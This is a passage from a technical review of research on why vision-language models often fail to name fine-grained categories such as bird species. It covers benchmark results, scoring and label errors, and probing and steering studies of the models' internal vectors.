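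Kim and Ji then adapted the clinical test of naming from a definition, giving LLaVA-1.5 a written list of a thing's visible features instead of its photograph. The model named the right class more often from the list than from the photograph. Like AA, it could therefore produce some names from a description that it did not produce from sight. But the comparison favours the text, because the lists came from Wikipedia, which picks out the features that matter, while a photograph of a bird may have the wing bars hidden behind a branch.

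They also asked the VLMs for the features that set a class apart, giving them either a photograph or only the name of the class, and measured how closely each answer matched the Wikipedia list. Answers from the name generally matched better. On a measure of shared words that runs from 0 to 100, GPT-4V scored 24.3 from the name and 22.7 from the photograph, while the smaller LLaVA-1.5 scored 22.3 and 17.5. This suggests that VLMs leave out distinguishing features when they write about a photograph, but the evidence is weak. Most of the differences are small, and on a measure of shared word pairs, the larger LLaVA-1.5 did slightly better from the photograph. Matching Wikipedia also doesn't show that a description is distinctive. A photograph shows one bird from one side, so even a perfect observer would list fewer of the species' features than an encyclopedia does.

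When Kim and Ji had GPT-4V list the distinctive features it could see before asking for the species, its accuracy on iNaturalist rose from 18.8 to 53.1 percent. Telling it to reason step by step raised accuracy only to 20–24 percent. GPT-4V could apparently recognise many species that it misnamed when asked directly. Listing features first did not help the open VLMs LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. Several of the percentages are multiples of 1/64, which suggests a small sample, so the size of GPT-4V's gain is uncertain.

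Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Distinctiveness and Fidelity of the Descriptions*, tested more directly whether descriptions can be used to distinguish classes. They asked three early open VLMs for the main visual features of the bird, dog, car or flower in each photograph. For each new description, they found the most similar one in a store of the same VLM's earlier descriptions and checked whether the two photographs showed the same class. A VLM that described every warbler species in the same words would fail this test even if the description was true. To check that the descriptions were also faithful, they used CLIP to measure how well each one matched its photograph, generated images from the descriptions, and asked people to rate a small sample.

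OpenFlamingo's descriptions were the most distinctive overall, but MiniGPT-4's were the most faithful. OpenFlamingo often gave a label instead of a description, and the label was sometimes wrong. One description of an otterhound read "Airedale Terrier. Photo Credit: Wikimedia Commons." A wrong label can still pass the test, because a VLM that regularly calls otterhounds Airedales will produce matching descriptions of them. All three VLMs did badly on birds and well on cars, where reading the badge is often enough to identify the car. MiniGPT-4's descriptions became more distinctive as they got longer, up to the point where it began to add stock remarks such as "There is a blue sky".

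### When does a description fit too many classes?

A correct description of a bird can fit many species. The Caltech-UCSD collection of bird photographs, which many of these experiments use, contains 200 species. Suppose that "a small bird with a yellow head and a dark tail" is true of 50 of them. Someone who picks at random among those 50 will name the right species 2 percent of the time. Identifying one species out of 200 takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6, bits of information, and the description supplies only log₂ (200/50), or 2. A VLM could therefore describe every bird correctly at this level of detail and score 2 percent on species without any dissociation between describing and recognising, because having only those 2 bits of information would explain both results.

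A description must therefore be judged at the level of the class. If the class is a species, a correct description must be true of that species and false of the others in the set. Whether a description is correct therefore depends on the other species in the set as well as on its wording. For example, "yellow head" is enough if only one bird in the set has a yellow head.

In *Help Me Identify*, Sampat, Patel and colleagues (2024) used short descriptions to recognise birds. One of their examples shows how easily such a description can fit the wrong species. They asked GPT-3, a language model that cannot take images, to describe a cardinal in three phrases, and it gave "Bright red", "Long Pointed Beak" and "Black Eyes". They turned each phrase into a yes-or-no question about a photograph, put the questions to a second model that accepts images, and classified the bird as a cardinal if at least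 two answers were yes. A male summer tanager should pass, because it is also red with dark eyes. The description leaves out the crest, the cardinal's most obvious feature, and gets the beak wrong, since a cardinal's beak is short and thick.

Answers to classification questions can be too general in the same way. Shown a Norway spruce, a VLM may answer "a conifer", which a strict scorer marks wrong. *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring correctness and specificity separately, with measures called hierarchical precision and hierarchical recall. Precision is the share of the categories implied by the answer that are right, and recall is the share of the true label's categories that the answer covers. "Conifer" gets full marks for precision but not for recall, while "Scots pine" loses marks on both.

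Correct but imprecise answers can account for most of an apparent failure, as Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026) found in *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open VLM, to identify cars and aircraft without a list of options, and used a language model to judge its answers. Only 8.1 percent were wrong. Another 74.5 percent were true but generic, as "dog" is for a Samoyed, 12.8 percent named a close parent category, and 3.9 percent named the exact class. Counting only exact answers as correct would give a failure rate of 96 percent.

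The VLM could often have been more specific. Adding "Be specific" to the prompt raised the share of exact answers to 12.5 percent, while 11.0 percent were wrong. Angheben and colleagues then trained the VLM on 3,000 photographs of birds, rewarding answers at least as specific as the best of its ten attempts at the same photograph. Afterwards it named the exact class for 25.2 percent of the cars and aircraft, but the share of wrong answers also rose, to 14.5 percent. Photographs of birds cannot have taught it car models, so it must already have connected some of these cars with their names.

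When the untrained version of the VLM answered 64 times for each photograph, its best answer was the exact class for 30.6 percent of the photographs. This estimate of the VLM's limit is an upper bound, because the best answer was chosen using the correct label, so lucky guesses counted. For about a quarter of the photographs, none of the answers was better than generic, so the VLM was not simply omitting a name it could produce for those cars and aircraft.

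### Results by category and by feature

Even when VLMs must choose from a list of options, and so can't fall back on a more general answer, their accuracy falls as the categories narrow. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, Hong-Tao Yu and colleagues tested InternVL3, an open VLM, on the Caltech-UCSD birds. It chose the right biological class, such as birds or insects, 99.8 percent of the time, the right genus 90.8 percent of the time and the right species 61.2 percent of the time. The wrong options for species came from the same genus, so the VLM had to make the distinctions that a general description leaves out. On yes-or-no questions about species it scored 62.5 percent, where guessing would give 50. These averages can hide large differences between species. On similar questions, LLaVA-1.5 scored close to 90 percent for some birds and about 30 percent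 for others.

Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, found a steeper decline when they gave the models no answer options. They tested 18 open VLMs on 100,000 photographs of organisms from ten groups. On average, the VLMs gave the right phylum for 72.5 percent of the photographs, family for 38.2 percent, genus for 24.7 percent and scientific name for 12.3 percent. A model that always answered "Chordata" would already score 50 percent on phylum, because half the photographs show chordates, the phylum that includes all animals with backbones.

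The best VLM gave the correct scientific name for 26.9 percent of the photographs. BioCLIP-2, a specialist encoder for living things, identified 54.4 percent correctly, which suggests that many of the photographs contain enough detail to identify the species. But BioCLIP-2 chose from a list of names, and its training data came from the same collection as the test photographs.

Rayeed and colleagues also asked for common names. The VLMs averaged 3.9 percent accuracy without options and 64.5 percent with four options, where guessing would give 25 percent. The researchers conclude that the VLMs have the knowledge but cannot retrieve it unprompted. This is probably true of some species, but the comparison exaggerates the effect. The VLMs gave the correct scientific name three times as often as the correct common name for the same photographs, so many of the failures may have come from organisms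 with more than one common name. The three wrong options were also random members of the same biological class, so a VLM that could tell only that a bird was a duck could reject an owl, a parrot and a finch without knowing which species of duck it was.

Results for individual features raise doubts about the claim that VLMs describe things well, which is the other half of the supposed dissociation. Yu and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions about particular features of the Caltech-UCSD birds. The table shows the percentage that three VLMs, two of them Google's Gemini models, got right.

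| Feature | InternVL3 | Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-3.5-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, all questions | 47.4 | 47.2 | 61.2 |
| Wing colour | 30.2 | 29.2 | 50.7 |
| Pattern, all questions | 50.1 | 56.1 | 65.0 |
| Shape, all questions | 31.0 | 48.8 | 47.2 |
| Tail shape | 10.4 | 32.1 | 23.5 |
| Bill length | 71.0 | 71.8 | 86.0 |
| Overall size | 52.6 | 52.7 | 55.9 |

InternVL3 gave the right wing colour for fewer than one bird in three. A VLM that describes a bird freely can mention its yellow head and leave out its wings, so the description can be accurate even if the model would answer a question about the wings incorrectly. Some of the errors may be in the labels, since people can disagree about whether a wing is buff or brown. The newer Gemini model did much better than its predecessor on colour and bill length, but no better on shape.

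Rayeed and colleagues tested 18 VLMs on describing the features of birds and naming birds from the same collection, with both scores on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models averaged 0.57 on features and 0.50 on names. The feature score includes partial credit for near misses in colour, which may account for some of the difference. On this evidence, VLMs are only slightly better at reporting a bird's detailed features than at naming it. The large gap between describing and classifying appears when researchers compare general descriptions with specific names.

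### How much depends on the scoring?

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, argue that much of the reported weakness of VLMs at classification comes from poor scoring and wrong labels. They tested five VLMs on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to suspension bridges. In the closed task, the VLM had to choose one of the 1,000 class names, all listed in the prompt. In the open task, the VLM answered freely, a text encoder turned its answer into a vector, and the class name with the nearest vector counted as its choice. The third task was multiple choice with four options.

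The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the closed and open tasks for four of the VLMs. The second column shows the closed task again, with any answer that was not on the list replaced by the nearest class name. The last column gives the better of each VLM's results in the second and third columns, after the researchers corrected the labels.

| | Closed, exact name | Closed, nearest name | Open, nearest name | Better result, corrected labels |
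|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.4 | 52.7 | 62.0 | 70.6 |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.1 | 64.3 | 59.2 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.9 | 66.7 | 68.7 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4o | 75.4 | 76.4 | 70.9 | 82.4 |

LLaVA-OneVision did far better when it answered freely than when it had to choose from a list of class names. In the closed task, more than a quarter of its answers were not on the list, and exact scoring counts these as wrong. Replacing them with the nearest class name recovered 9 points. Answering freely added another 9, so the long list itself seems to have lowered its score. The form of the answer mattered even more. On a sample of 625 photographs, the model scored 42.6 percent when it had to name the class and 7.7 percent when it had to give the class's number from a list, so the lower score is not evidence that it could not recognise the objects.

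GPT-4o and InternVL3.5 did better with the list, so neither way of asking is best for every VLM. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that VLMs always did worse without a list, but their scoring required the exact label. Matching answers to the nearest name could instead give too much credit to vague answers. This does not seem to happen very often, since the matching assigned only a third of GPT-4o's off-list answers to a correct class.

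Multiple-choice tests can make a VLM look much better at classification than it is. On the same sample of 625 photographs, GPT-4o scored 99.6 percent when the three wrong options were random. It scored 90.7 percent when Kisel and colleagues chose wrong options that another classifier tended to confuse with the right one, and 74.7 percent when given the full list of classes. A high score on four options, like the 64.5 percent for common names, is therefore weak evidence that a VLM can tell a species from its closest relatives.

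ImageNet's labels were the other problem. Kisel and colleagues had annotators relabel 31,250 photographs from 625 of the classes. In almost 10 percent of the photographs, the annotators found objects from ImageNet classes, but none that matched the original label. In 38 percent, they found objects from more than one class, and the researchers now counted any of those classes as correct. With the new labels, GPT-4o's score rose from 76.4 to 82.4 percent. EVA-02 was the best of the supervised models, which learn directly from ImageNet's labelled photographs. Its score stayed at 90 percent, so the gap between the two models shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7.

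The scoring counted every answer as correct for the roughly 4 percent of photographs that showed nothing from any ImageNet class. This seems too generous, but leaving those photographs out lowers both scores by less than a percentage point, to 81.6 percent for GPT-4o and 89.6 percent for EVA-02.

The supervised model EVA-02 gained nothing from the corrections, probably because it had learned the original labels, including their mistakes. On mislabelled photographs that showed one class of object, EVA-02 gave the corrected label 27 percent of the time and GPT-4o 38 percent. Part of EVA-02's lead on the original labels therefore came from reproducing their errors.

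### What gap remains?

Wrong labels cannot explain the whole difference. In the cleanest comparison, on the 16,177 photographs that show a single class of object and have the same old and new label, GPT-4o scored 86.1 percent and EVA-02 scored 96.4 percent. EVA-02 has the advantage of training on exactly these classes, but a VLM that recognises an object and can choose from a list should not need that training.

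The relabelling also left out most of the wildlife, because the annotators lacked the expertise to tell similar species apart. It therefore provides little evidence about warblers or dragonflies, where the failures are worst. However, Kisel and colleagues tested four classes from the weasel family, using an expert's labels for 159 photographs. GPT-4o's score rose from 64.2 percent with the original labels to 84.3 percent with the expert's, while EVA-02's rose from 73.6 to 80.5 percent, which put GPT-4o ahead.

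GPT-4o recognised only 18 percent of the polecats, while EVA-02 recognised 82 percent. The polecat is the wild ancestor of the domestic ferret and looks very similar. GPT-4o identified every domestic ferret correctly, so it may have called most of the polecats ferrets. If so, it could have described a polecat's long body and dark mask accurately, but the description would also have fitted a ferret.

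Training on very few examples can narrow the gap. *Fine-R1* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter VLM trained on four photographs per class scored 91.7 percent on those classes when choosing from a set of categories. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 84.0 percent on the same test. Four photographs provide little information about what a species looks like, so the training may partly have taught the VLM to use what it already knew.

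The gap persists in the newest proprietary models tested. In June 2026 Yu and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini-3.5-flash still became less accurate as the categories narrowed, on both the Caltech-UCSD birds and iNaturalist, and had difficulty with closely related species. The questions supplied the possible answers, so overly general answers cannot explain the decline.

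## Is the missing information inside the model?

A VLM that picks the wrong warbler from a list may lack the details that separate the species, or it may have them in its internal vectors and fail to use them. Its answers look the same in either case, so researchers use probes to look inside. A linear probe takes a vector h from the VLM, computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

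p(class | h) = softmax(A·h + b)

Here A contains a row of weights for each class, and b contains a constant for each. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose h has only two numbers, (2, 1), the probe's weights are (1, 0) for the prothonotary warbler and (0, 1) for the yellow-headed warbler, and both constants are zero. The scores are then 2 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.73 and 0.27. If the photograph shows a yellow-headed warbler, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.3, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it.

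The probe is trained on many photographs, and its score is the share of new photographs that it classifies correctly. Since a linear probe can only weight the numbers in a vector and add them up, it does well only if the vectors for different classes already lie in regions that flat boundaries can separate. A linear probe can still have many weights. The vectors in LLaVA-1.5-7B have 4,096 numbers, so a probe for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet has about 4.1 million.

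### LLaVA-1.5 and ImageNet

In 2024 Zhang and colleagues used probes to find out why VLMs classified images so much worse than their own vision encoders. LLaVA-1.5-7B named the right class for 22.8 percent of ImageNet photographs when it answered freely. CLIP, its vision encoder, scored 74.8 percent by itself when choosing among the class names.

Rewording the question made little difference, but a different way of reading the VLM's answer helped a lot. Instead of letting it write, the researchers computed the probability it gave to each of the 1,000 class names and took the highest, which raised its score to 35.3 percent. They then corrected for names that the VLM found probable even without the picture, by ranking each name by

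t · p(name | image, question) + (1 − t) · p(name | question)

When t is greater than 1, a name loses points for being probable without the image. This correction for the language prior brought the score to 47.6 percent. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for ImageNet and for collections of flowers and cars.

| | ImageNet | Flowers | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, free answer | 22.8 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
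| LLaVA-1.5-7B, best scoring method | 47.6 | 26.8 | 48.8 |
| CLIP, choosing among class names | 74.8 | 76.0 | 77.5 |
| Probe on LLaVA-1.5-7B's last layer | 77.1 | 96.2 | 82.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B with its projector fine-tuned | 85.7 | 97.6 | 90.4 |
| CLIP with a trained linear classifier | 85.2 | 98.6 | 91.5 |

The gap between 22.8 and 77.1 percent overstates how much information LLaVA-1.5 left unused. The probe was trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, while the VLM was not and had to produce the exact label. It is fairer to compare the VLM's 47.6 percent with CLIP's 74.8 percent, because both systems chose among the same names without training on ImageNet. The VLM still scored 27 points lower, even though its encoder could already link the pictures to their names.

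The probe did almost as well, at 76.9 percent, when it used only the vector of the last token before the answer. The VLM chooses the first word of its answer from this same vector. It also uses a linear readout, but with a row of weights for each token in its vocabulary instead of each class. So the information was in the vector from which the VLM begins its answer, but the VLM's readout often did not turn it into the right name.

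Zhang and colleagues blame the training data. They counted how often each ImageNet class appeared in LLaVA-1.5's training data. The model scored 82.7 percent on classes that appeared more than 10,000 times and 3.0 percent on those appearing fewer than 10 times. The rank correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.76. CLIP's accuracy showed no such correlation, so the rare classes were not simply harder to tell apart by sight. But generic answers may account for part of the effect, since everyday words are more likely to match the names of common classes than those of rare breeds.

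Fine-tuning the projector alone raised the score to 85.7 percent, and the correlation with frequency disappeared after fine-tuning. Training on captions that included the class name, such as "A guinea pig playing in the grass", worked nearly as well as training on classification questions. Such training may have revealed an existing ability or taught a new one, but in either case the encoder must have supplied enough detail for it to work.

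Training a VLM to name objects did not always help it answer questions about them. Zhang and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions about the objects, such as where an animal comes from, without naming them. Training LLaVA-1.5 on ImageNet together with its original data raised its score on these questions from 38.0 to 49.8 percent, close to the 55.9 percent the original model scored when given the name. Training on ImageNet alone lowered the score to 30.6 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent. This drop probably reflects damage to the model's general ability to answer questions, but it means that a high naming score is not enough to show recognition.

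### From the encoder to the answer

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained separate linear probes on the outputs of the encoder, the projector and the language model to find out where the information stops being useful. They compared the probes' results with the VLM's written answers to multiple-choice questions. The table shows the percentages for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| | Encoder probe | Projector probe | Language-model probe | Written answer |
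|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 96.8 | 95.8 | 91.1 | 90.2 |
| Dog breeds | 91.9 | 88.7 | 25.9 | 19.9 |
| Bird species | 92.2 | 87.3 | 34.1 | 34.6 |
| Counting up to four objects | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Left, right, above or below | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 |

For dogs and birds, the projector preserved most of the information, and the large drop came afterwards. Chandhok and colleagues attribute the drop to poor joint training of the projector and language model, and found that only 0.17 percent of the LLaVA fine-tuning data concerned dog breeds. A larger language model narrowed the gap but did not close it. In the related LLaVA-NeXT models, increasing the language model from 7 to 34 billion parameters raised the score on dog breeds from 31.0 to 49.4 percent, while the encoder probe stayed at about 90 percent.

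Zhang and colleagues' probe on the last layer suggests that the language model does not destroy the information. They read the vectors of the image and the question, before the VLM had answered, whereas Chandhok and colleagues averaged the vectors of the tokens in the answer. Once a VLM has written "beagle", the answer's vectors may mostly reflect the word it chose, which would explain why Chandhok and colleagues' probe scored about the same as the written answer. This explanation is not certain, because the two experiments also used different photographs and prompts. Still, a low score at one position does not show that the information is missing everywhere in that layer.

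The results for spatial position show more clearly that a probe can miss information. LLaVA-1.5 answered 63 percent of these questions correctly, but the probe on its encoder was right only 50 percent of the time. Without an image, its language model scored 25.6 percent, where guessing would give 25, so the answers depended on the picture. All the VLM's information about the picture came through the encoder, so the encoder's vectors must have contained information that the probe missed. One likely reason is that the researchers averaged the vectors of all the patches before giving them to the probe, which discards much of the information about where things are.

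In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) tested VLMs that combined one of four vision encoders with the same language model. They used six tasks that require little knowledge of the world, and only the depth task needed a trained probe to read the answer from the encoder. In three of the other tasks, one picture has a marked point and another has four, and the VLM must choose which of the four matches. To read the encoder's answer on these three, the researchers compared its vector at the marked point with its vectors at the four candidates and chose the candidate with the highest cosine similarity.

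These are the percentages for DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text.

| | Encoder alone | VLM | VLM with blank image | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same part of two similar objects | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 | 25 |
| Same point in two views of a scene | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 | 25 |
| Parts with the same function | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 | 25 |
| Which object is closer | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 50 |
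| Matching artistic style | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 | 50 |
| Which object is different | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 | 25–33 |

The encoder did better than the VLM on every task, and the VLM's letter choices looked much the same with a blank image as with the real ones. Fu and colleagues applied their readouts at successive layers in four of the tasks to check whether the projector or the language model had degraded the information. The information mostly survived, although for DINOv2 it fell sharply in the last layer on function and artistic style. Degraded vectors are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the VLMs' failures.

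An unsuitable prompt did not seem to be the cause either. Fu and colleagues put up to ten vectors in front of the question and trained them on 1,000 examples, which helped very little. They also fine-tuned the encoder, the projector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples, with the same number of trainable weights each time. Fine-tuning the language model generally helped most, though the gain was smaller when the task was to find the different object. It also increased the language model's attention to the marked points.

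The comparison favours the encoder, because the researchers gave its readout the positions of the marked points, while the VLMs had to find the points and match each one to its letter. The VLMs may therefore fail these tasks partly because they don't find the markers. This cannot explain the results for artistic style, because that task has no markers. But it does require comparing several pictures, and the VLMs had been trained mainly on single ones.

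### How many labels does a readout need?

Zhang and colleagues' probe could learn from about 1.3 million labelled photographs, whereas Mitra, Huang and colleagues (2025) used about 20 per class in *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features*. Their method uses attention heads, the parts of a language model that gather information from other tokens. Each head produces a vector for the last token, and the researchers averaged each head's vectors over the examples of each class. They kept the 20 heads whose averages classified the examples best. To classify a new photograph, they compared each of these heads' vectors with its class averages, counted the most similar class as that head's vote, and picked the class with the most votes.

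On birds, with four options, LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 85.3 percent when it answered in words and 97.5 percent with this method. The score rose from 83.2 to 99.6 percent on flowers, and from 92.5 to 97.5 percent on ImageNet with 16 options. Fine-tuning the VLM on the same twenty examples per class raised its score on birds to only 91.8 percent. Twenty examples are too few to teach a system from scratch what most birds look like, so the heads must already have separated the classes well. But four options may make the task easy, and the VLM's written answers were already good.

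The useful information in these attention heads may have come from the encoder and passed through the language model without improving. On satellite photographs, averaging vectors from SigLIP, the type of encoder that LLaVA-OneVision uses, gave 88.2 percent with the same number of examples, compared with 86.7 percent for the attention heads and 66.5 percent for the VLM's answers.

### When the encoder lacks the detail

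With medical images, the information seems to be missing much earlier in the model. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Hype*, tested 14 open medical VLMs on breast ultrasounds, CT scans for COVID-19 and chest X-rays of children with and without pneumonia. They trained probes on every layer, from the start of the encoder to the end of the language model. The probes were small two-layer networks, so they could also detect patterns that a linear probe would miss.

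On the chest X-rays, the probe on the encoder of ShizhenGPT-7B-VL scored 74.5 percent, and the complete VLM, fine-tuned on the task, scored 73.7 percent. But when the researchers took the encoder out and trained it directly to classify the X-rays, it scored 88.3 percent. For MedGemma-1.5-4B, the corresponding scores were 69.9, 70.0 and 85.2 percent. The X-rays therefore contained useful details that the original encoders did not output in a form that the probe or the rest of the VLM could use. The scores appear to come from the collection's usual test set of 624 images, 390 of which show pneumonia. Always answering "pneumonia" on that set would score 62.5 percent, not far below the scores around 70.

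The evidence does not quite prove that the details were absent from the encoder's output, since probes can miss details that are present. In some of the models, probes on the X-rays became less accurate in the later layers of the encoder, which suggests that the encoder first picked up some of the details and then lost them. The gap between probing the encoder and training it directly was smaller on the other two collections, and was only 1.5 points for ShizhenGPT on the CT scans.

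Zhu and colleagues also let the encoders of two VLMs change while fine-tuning the whole system to write the correct answer. Averaged over the three collections, this made almost no difference. Training the encoder directly on the classes worked much better, so the encoder could learn to distinguish them but did not learn this well when trained through the language model. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the encoder already supplied the necessary detail, and adjusting the projector was enough.

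The choice of encoder also matters for ordinary photographs. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that replacing CLIP with a stronger encoder raised scores on fine-grained categories by 4.5 points if the projector was first trained separately, and by 2.8 points if it was not. A VLM can therefore have a weak encoder and also use the encoder's output poorly.

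### Could the probe have learned the classes itself?

When a probe scores 77 percent after training on labelled photographs, part of that score may reflect what the probe learned in training. Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised this problem for probes of language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, arguing that if a vector preserves everything in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from it. The pixels of an X-ray are an extreme case, because they contain all the information in the picture. Training a whole encoder on them amounts to training an enormous probe. Its success shows that the information is in the X-ray, but not that the VLM has extracted it.

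Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring a probe's capacity to memorise. Their probes had to label each word in a sentence as a noun, verb or other part of speech, using vectors from a language model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. The word "dog" might always have label 17, for example. Nothing about grammar could help with these labels, so a probe could only succeed by identifying each word and memorising its label. They defined

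selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of only 4.5. The more complex probe was slightly more accurate on the real task, but it could learn arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones.

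*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how briefly one can encode the labels using the vectors. This measure reflects both the final accuracy and how hard it is to extract the information.

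As a control, Chandhok and colleagues randomly shuffled the image labels. Their probes for dog breeds then scored between 4.7 and 6.1 percent, about what guessing would give. They take this as support for their method, but it is a weaker test than Hewitt and Liang's. In Hewitt and Liang's test, words from the training sentences can recur in the test sentences with the same random labels, so a probe can score well by memorising them. A new photograph of a dog has no connection with the shuffled labels, so even a probe that had memorised every training photograph would score at chance. A closer equivalent would give each photograph a random label and test the probe on slightly altered copies of the same photographs.

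The other experiments give better reasons to trust the results. Most of Fu and colleagues' readouts used no labels, so they cannot have learned the tasks, and Mitra and colleagues needed only a few examples per class. It is therefore hard to believe that the results come entirely from what the probes learned. For recognition, though, no control task removes a further difficulty. A probe for warblers may detect two groups of photographs and learn from the labels which group to call "prothonotary warbler", even if the VLM itself does not connect either group with a name, a habitat or anything else.

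A probe resembles the clinical matching test, which Rubens and Benson's patient passed with drawings he could not identify. A successful probe shows that a VLM's vectors differ consistently between species, but the names come from the labels used to train the probe, much as an examiner might tell the patient which drawing was the pipe.

### What does changing the vectors add?

Even information that the VLM itself extracted may not affect its answer, because its later steps may not use the pattern that the probe uses. Researchers test this by changing the vectors and checking whether the answer changes. Kaduri and colleagues ran a similar test by blocking connections inside a VLM, and found that its descriptions lost detail.

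*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* found that certain directions in the vectors corresponded to visual concepts such as colours. Adding such a direction, a method called steering, could make a VLM treat a red flower as blue. This shows that the direction influences the answer, which a probe cannot show. The paper also found that VLMs tended to make particular errors when the directions for the concepts overlapped.

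El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, used probing and steering to study why VLMs miscount objects. They tested two InternVL2 and two Qwen3-VL models on pictures of one to nine objects. Probes could often recover the right count even when the VLM gave a wrong one. They trained one set of probes to predict the true count and another to predict the VLM's answer, and the two sets relied on partly different directions in the vectors.

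They then used the weights of a probe for the true count to steer the VLM. If w(7) holds the probe's weights for seven objects and w(6) its weights for six, then w(7) − w(6) points from "six" towards "seven". When a VLM answered six for a picture of seven objects, they scaled this direction to length 1 and added it to the vector of the last token in the prompt:

new vector = old vector + α · r · direction

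Here r is the typical size of the numbers in the old vector, and α sets the strength of the push. On all four collections of artificial pictures, steering raised accuracy over a broad range of strengths, while pushing in random directions lowered it.

This is good evidence that the directions affect the VLM's count, but weaker evidence that the VLM had the right count and failed to report it. The researchers had to know the correct answer to choose the direction, and pushing a VLM towards "seven" might make it answer "seven" even if it contained no information about how many objects there were. The comparison with random directions also favours steering. If the VLM has already answered correctly, the two sets of weights are the same and there is no direction to push in, so steering can only change wrong answers, whereas a random push can also spoil right ones.

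In a second experiment, El-Shangiti and colleagues trained a probe to detect when the VLM had probably miscounted, and asked the VLM again only in those cases. This method did not require the correct count for the picture being tested, and it raised accuracy by up to 15.6 points. The VLM had to produce the better answer itself, though asking again hinted that its first answer was wrong. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu and colleagues (2026) also used the model's own signals, masking images to highlight the regions that mattered most in the VLM's deeper layers. This improved accuracy in four model families without further training.

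A similar experiment could help distinguish recognition from naming. Researchers could find a direction that separates yellow-headed from prothonotary warblers and use it to steer a VLM as it answers questions about new photographs. If steering changed the species name but not the VLM's answers about where the bird lives or what it eats, the direction would be linked only to a word. If those answers also changed, even when neither the question nor the answer included the name, the direction would give access to stored knowledge about the species.

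## Why does information inside the model fail to reach the answer?

Fu and colleagues found that most of their VLMs' failures at matching points between pictures arose in the language model, but they did not explain what went wrong there. Researchers have since suggested that the language model can only compare things it has words for, that it cannot use vectors unlike those of text, or that it identifies things too late to recall facts about them.

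### Things without names

*VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that VLMs compare pictures by turning what they see into words. If the marked point in each picture is a pedal, the VLM can call both "the pedal" and match the words. The joint between two tubes of a bicycle frame has no common name, so the VLM relies on a rough description, which may be wrong.

To test this, they had VLMs match a marked point in one picture to one of four in another, as Fu and colleagues did. Some points were on parts of photographed objects, with or without a common name. Other pictures showed stars and other familiar shapes, random squiggles, celebrities' faces, or faces of people who do not exist. Their readout again picked the option whose vectors were most similar to those at the marked point, but this time the vectors came from inside the language model. The table shows the percentage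 of correct matches for the open VLM Qwen3-VL-8B, where guessing would give 25%.

| | Direct answer | Step-by-step answer | Similarity readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object parts with names | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Object parts without names | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Familiar shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Squiggles | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |
| Celebrities' faces | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 |
| Unknown faces | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 |

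The VLM's better score was 3.3 points below the readout on named parts and 13.7 points below on unnamed ones. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on both kinds of part but lowered it by 19.4 points on squiggles. In one example, a smaller VLM described a squiggle as having a "roof-like" top, reported the same roof on another squiggle, and chose the wrong one. With faces, the gap was about the same for famous and unknown people, though in the smallest Qwen3-VL model it was 20.1 points for famous people and 29.7 for unknown ones.

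The readout needed no training, but like Fu and colleagues' readout, it received the positions of all the points, which the VLM had to find. Shahgir and colleagues also reported the readout's score from whichever layer did best. The unnamed parts also seem inherently harder to match, since the readout scored 7 points lower on them.

For evidence that names matter inside the VLM, Shahgir and colleagues used a method called the *logit lens*. At its last layer, a language model turns a vector h into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens does the same with vectors from earlier layers:

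p = softmax(U · LayerNorm(h))

U contains a row of weights for each token, and LayerNorm rescales h to the range that U normally receives. When Gemma-3-12B received a picture of a star, the most probable token at one image position was unrelated to the picture until about layer 30. It then became "triangle" and "pointed", then "star", and finally "five".

The researchers collected the most probable tokens for each shape and measured how little the sets for two shapes overlapped:

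distance = 1 − (tokens in both sets ÷ tokens in either set)

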